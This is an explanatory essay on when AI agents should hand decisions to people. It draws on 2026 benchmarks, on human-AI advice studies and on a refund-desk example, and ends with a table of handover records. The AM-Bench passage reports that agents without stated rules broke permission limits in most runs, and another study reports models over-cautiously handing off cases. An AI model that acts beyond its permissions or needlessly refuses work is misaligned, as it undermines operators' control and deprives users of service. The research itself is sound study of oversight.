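Several experiments in 2026 removed information from tasks and gave language-model agents a way to ask for it. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), each of 300 programming and database tasks had three to five gaps, such as a request to count "quick" pit stops with no time limit. The agent could put questions to a simulated colleague, who answered only if a question addressed one of the gaps. These are the results for the database tasks:

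| Model | Solved with all the information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

On the programming tasks, the same models solved 67% to 85% of them when given all the information and 1% to 9% when they had to ask for what was missing. The benchmark is strict, because an agent that misses one gap fails the whole task. But the agents mostly guessed even though the colleague they could ask always had the answer, which makes the test easier than real life.

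Agents can't solve this by asking everything at the start. Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions covering 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. Waiting is risky too. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing information at fixed points during a task. When the goal was unclear, agents succeeded at least once in three attempts on 78% of tasks if the information came after 10% of the work, 39% if it came after 70%, and 40% if it never came. Some of their comparisons rest on only a handful of tasks.

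They also let three models ask at any point, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of the sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, on average about halfway through the work. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Missing permissions seem to be a bigger problem than missing goals. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models with four kinds of agent software on 48 tasks, for 20,160 runs in total. When they left out the rules about what agents were allowed to do, the agents finished just as many tasks, but the share of runs that broke no rule fell from 98.7% to 4.7%.

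Part of this drop was unavoidable because the agents couldn't have known the exact rules. It is more worrying that their own questions would have helped so little. The researchers estimated the results if every agent that asked something had then performed as it did with full information. With missing goals, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6%. With missing rules, only 9.4% of runs would have avoided a violation. An agent that doesn't know its goal often gets stuck and has a reason to ask, but one that lacks permission can carry on without noticing.

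The software around the model had a large effect on how often agents asked questions. They asked in 26.6% of the incomplete tasks with one program and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. A firm therefore has to test the whole agent it plans to use, not just the model.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether models weigh the risk of a mistake against the burden of asking a person. They used records of human decisions, such as loan approvals and labels for toxic comments, and told eight models how reliable a prediction was likely to be in each case. GPT-5-mini handed over about half of its cases when its chance of being right was 53%. Two other models were so cautious that the fitted value for this halfway point was above 100%. The researchers also estimated each model's confidence in its own predictions, which was higher than its actual accuracy in 66% of the comparisons.

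Instructions helped, especially when models had time to reason. Telling GPT-5-mini that a mistake is four times as bad as a handover, and letting it reason for longer, raised its share of correct choices between acting and handing over from 65% to 87%. Fine-tuning another model on worked examples raised that model's share to nearly 100%, but it had learned to calculate the answer from a stated reliability figure. When the researchers withheld that figure, which a refund agent facing hidden context would also lack, the model's score fell to about 84%.

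Agents seem to do somewhat better in real use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined why its programming agent, Claude Code, pauses during tasks. It paused to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13% and to get approval in 11%. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude itself classified the reasons, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not be pausing at the right moments.

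### Handovers that don't help

More questions aren't always better. In *HiL-Bench*, Gemini asked about nearly as many of the database gaps as Claude, but almost two thirds of its questions were irrelevant. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask programmers only about things that affect the task and that they are likely to know. The model solved about as many tasks as GPT-5 but asked an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

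People may also accept the agent's suggestion too readily. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, cite a review of 53 articles that compared people alone, algorithms alone, and people helped by an algorithm. People with help did best in only 16 of the articles. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm should sometimes make no recommendation, so that the person has to think the case through. In their hiring experiment, the most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure. People who used it did better than either people or algorithms alone.

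Withholding advice can also be wrong. *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that estimates, for each case, how much an extra piece of information would reduce a person's errors, and shows it only if the benefit is large enough. In two studies, this worked at least as well as letting people choose when to see a machine's prediction. It seems sensible for a refund agent to show the clerk the facts first, and its suggestion only after the clerk has formed a view. That takes time, though, and *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) points out that people already spend a lot of time reconciling their judgment with advice that contradicts it.

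The most basic failure is to send a case to someone who knows no more than the agent. A manager who sees only the refund form has the same recorded information as the agent, and will either guess or follow a personal habit. Automation makes this more likely, because clerks used to learn about hospital stays by taking customers' calls. If an agent now takes those calls and passes on only the form, nobody with authority hears the customer's reason. The person deciding needs the conversation itself or a way to contact the customer.

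A field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, shows that timing and effort matter too. In August 2024, according to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), about half of 647 customer-service workers began to supervise an AI agent that handled some of their chats. The experiment covered 680,676 chats. Customers gave lower ratings to the kinds of chats that the agent handled. The workers kept up the quality of service when the system passed on a technical problem it couldn't solve, but did worse when it passed on a customer who was already angry. In those chats, they sent fewer messages and looked less actively for information and solutions.

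Workers who stepped in on their own initiative, before the customer became too frustrated, did better. Wang and colleagues conclude that early intervention is essential, but they randomly assigned only the workers, not the timing of the handovers. Customers who get angry may have problems that are harder to solve at any stage. Still, an agent that asks a refund customer the same question four times before calling a clerk will probably leave that clerk with a harder conversation.

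### What to record

Each handover gives the firm a chance to capture what the original refund file left out. A few entries would make later cases much easier to interpret:

| Entry | What it can later help to settle |
|---|---|
| what the agent and the person each saw | whether two cases really looked alike to the people who decided them |
| the question, the answer and who gave it | whether a missing fact explains the choice |
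| who decided, and under which rule | whether the person had permission to choose |
| the person's view before and after seeing the agent's suggestion | whether the person contributed an independent judgment |
| whether the decision covers one case or all similar ones | whether the agent may repeat it |
| what happened afterwards | whether the decision turned out well |

Staff should give reasons for refusals as well as refunds. The form also needs an option for "no further facts", so that nobody takes an empty box to mean the customer had no reason. When the reason is medical, staff need only record that the customer was in hospital and whether anyone checked, without the diagnosis.

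Written reasons can still be inaccurate, so the firm should check some cases with a small noise audit. A second clerk gets the complete file, including the conversation, but does not see the first decision.

If last year's file had included these entries, the manager could have seen which late customers had given a good reason, and that Ines and Tom disagreed about the others.
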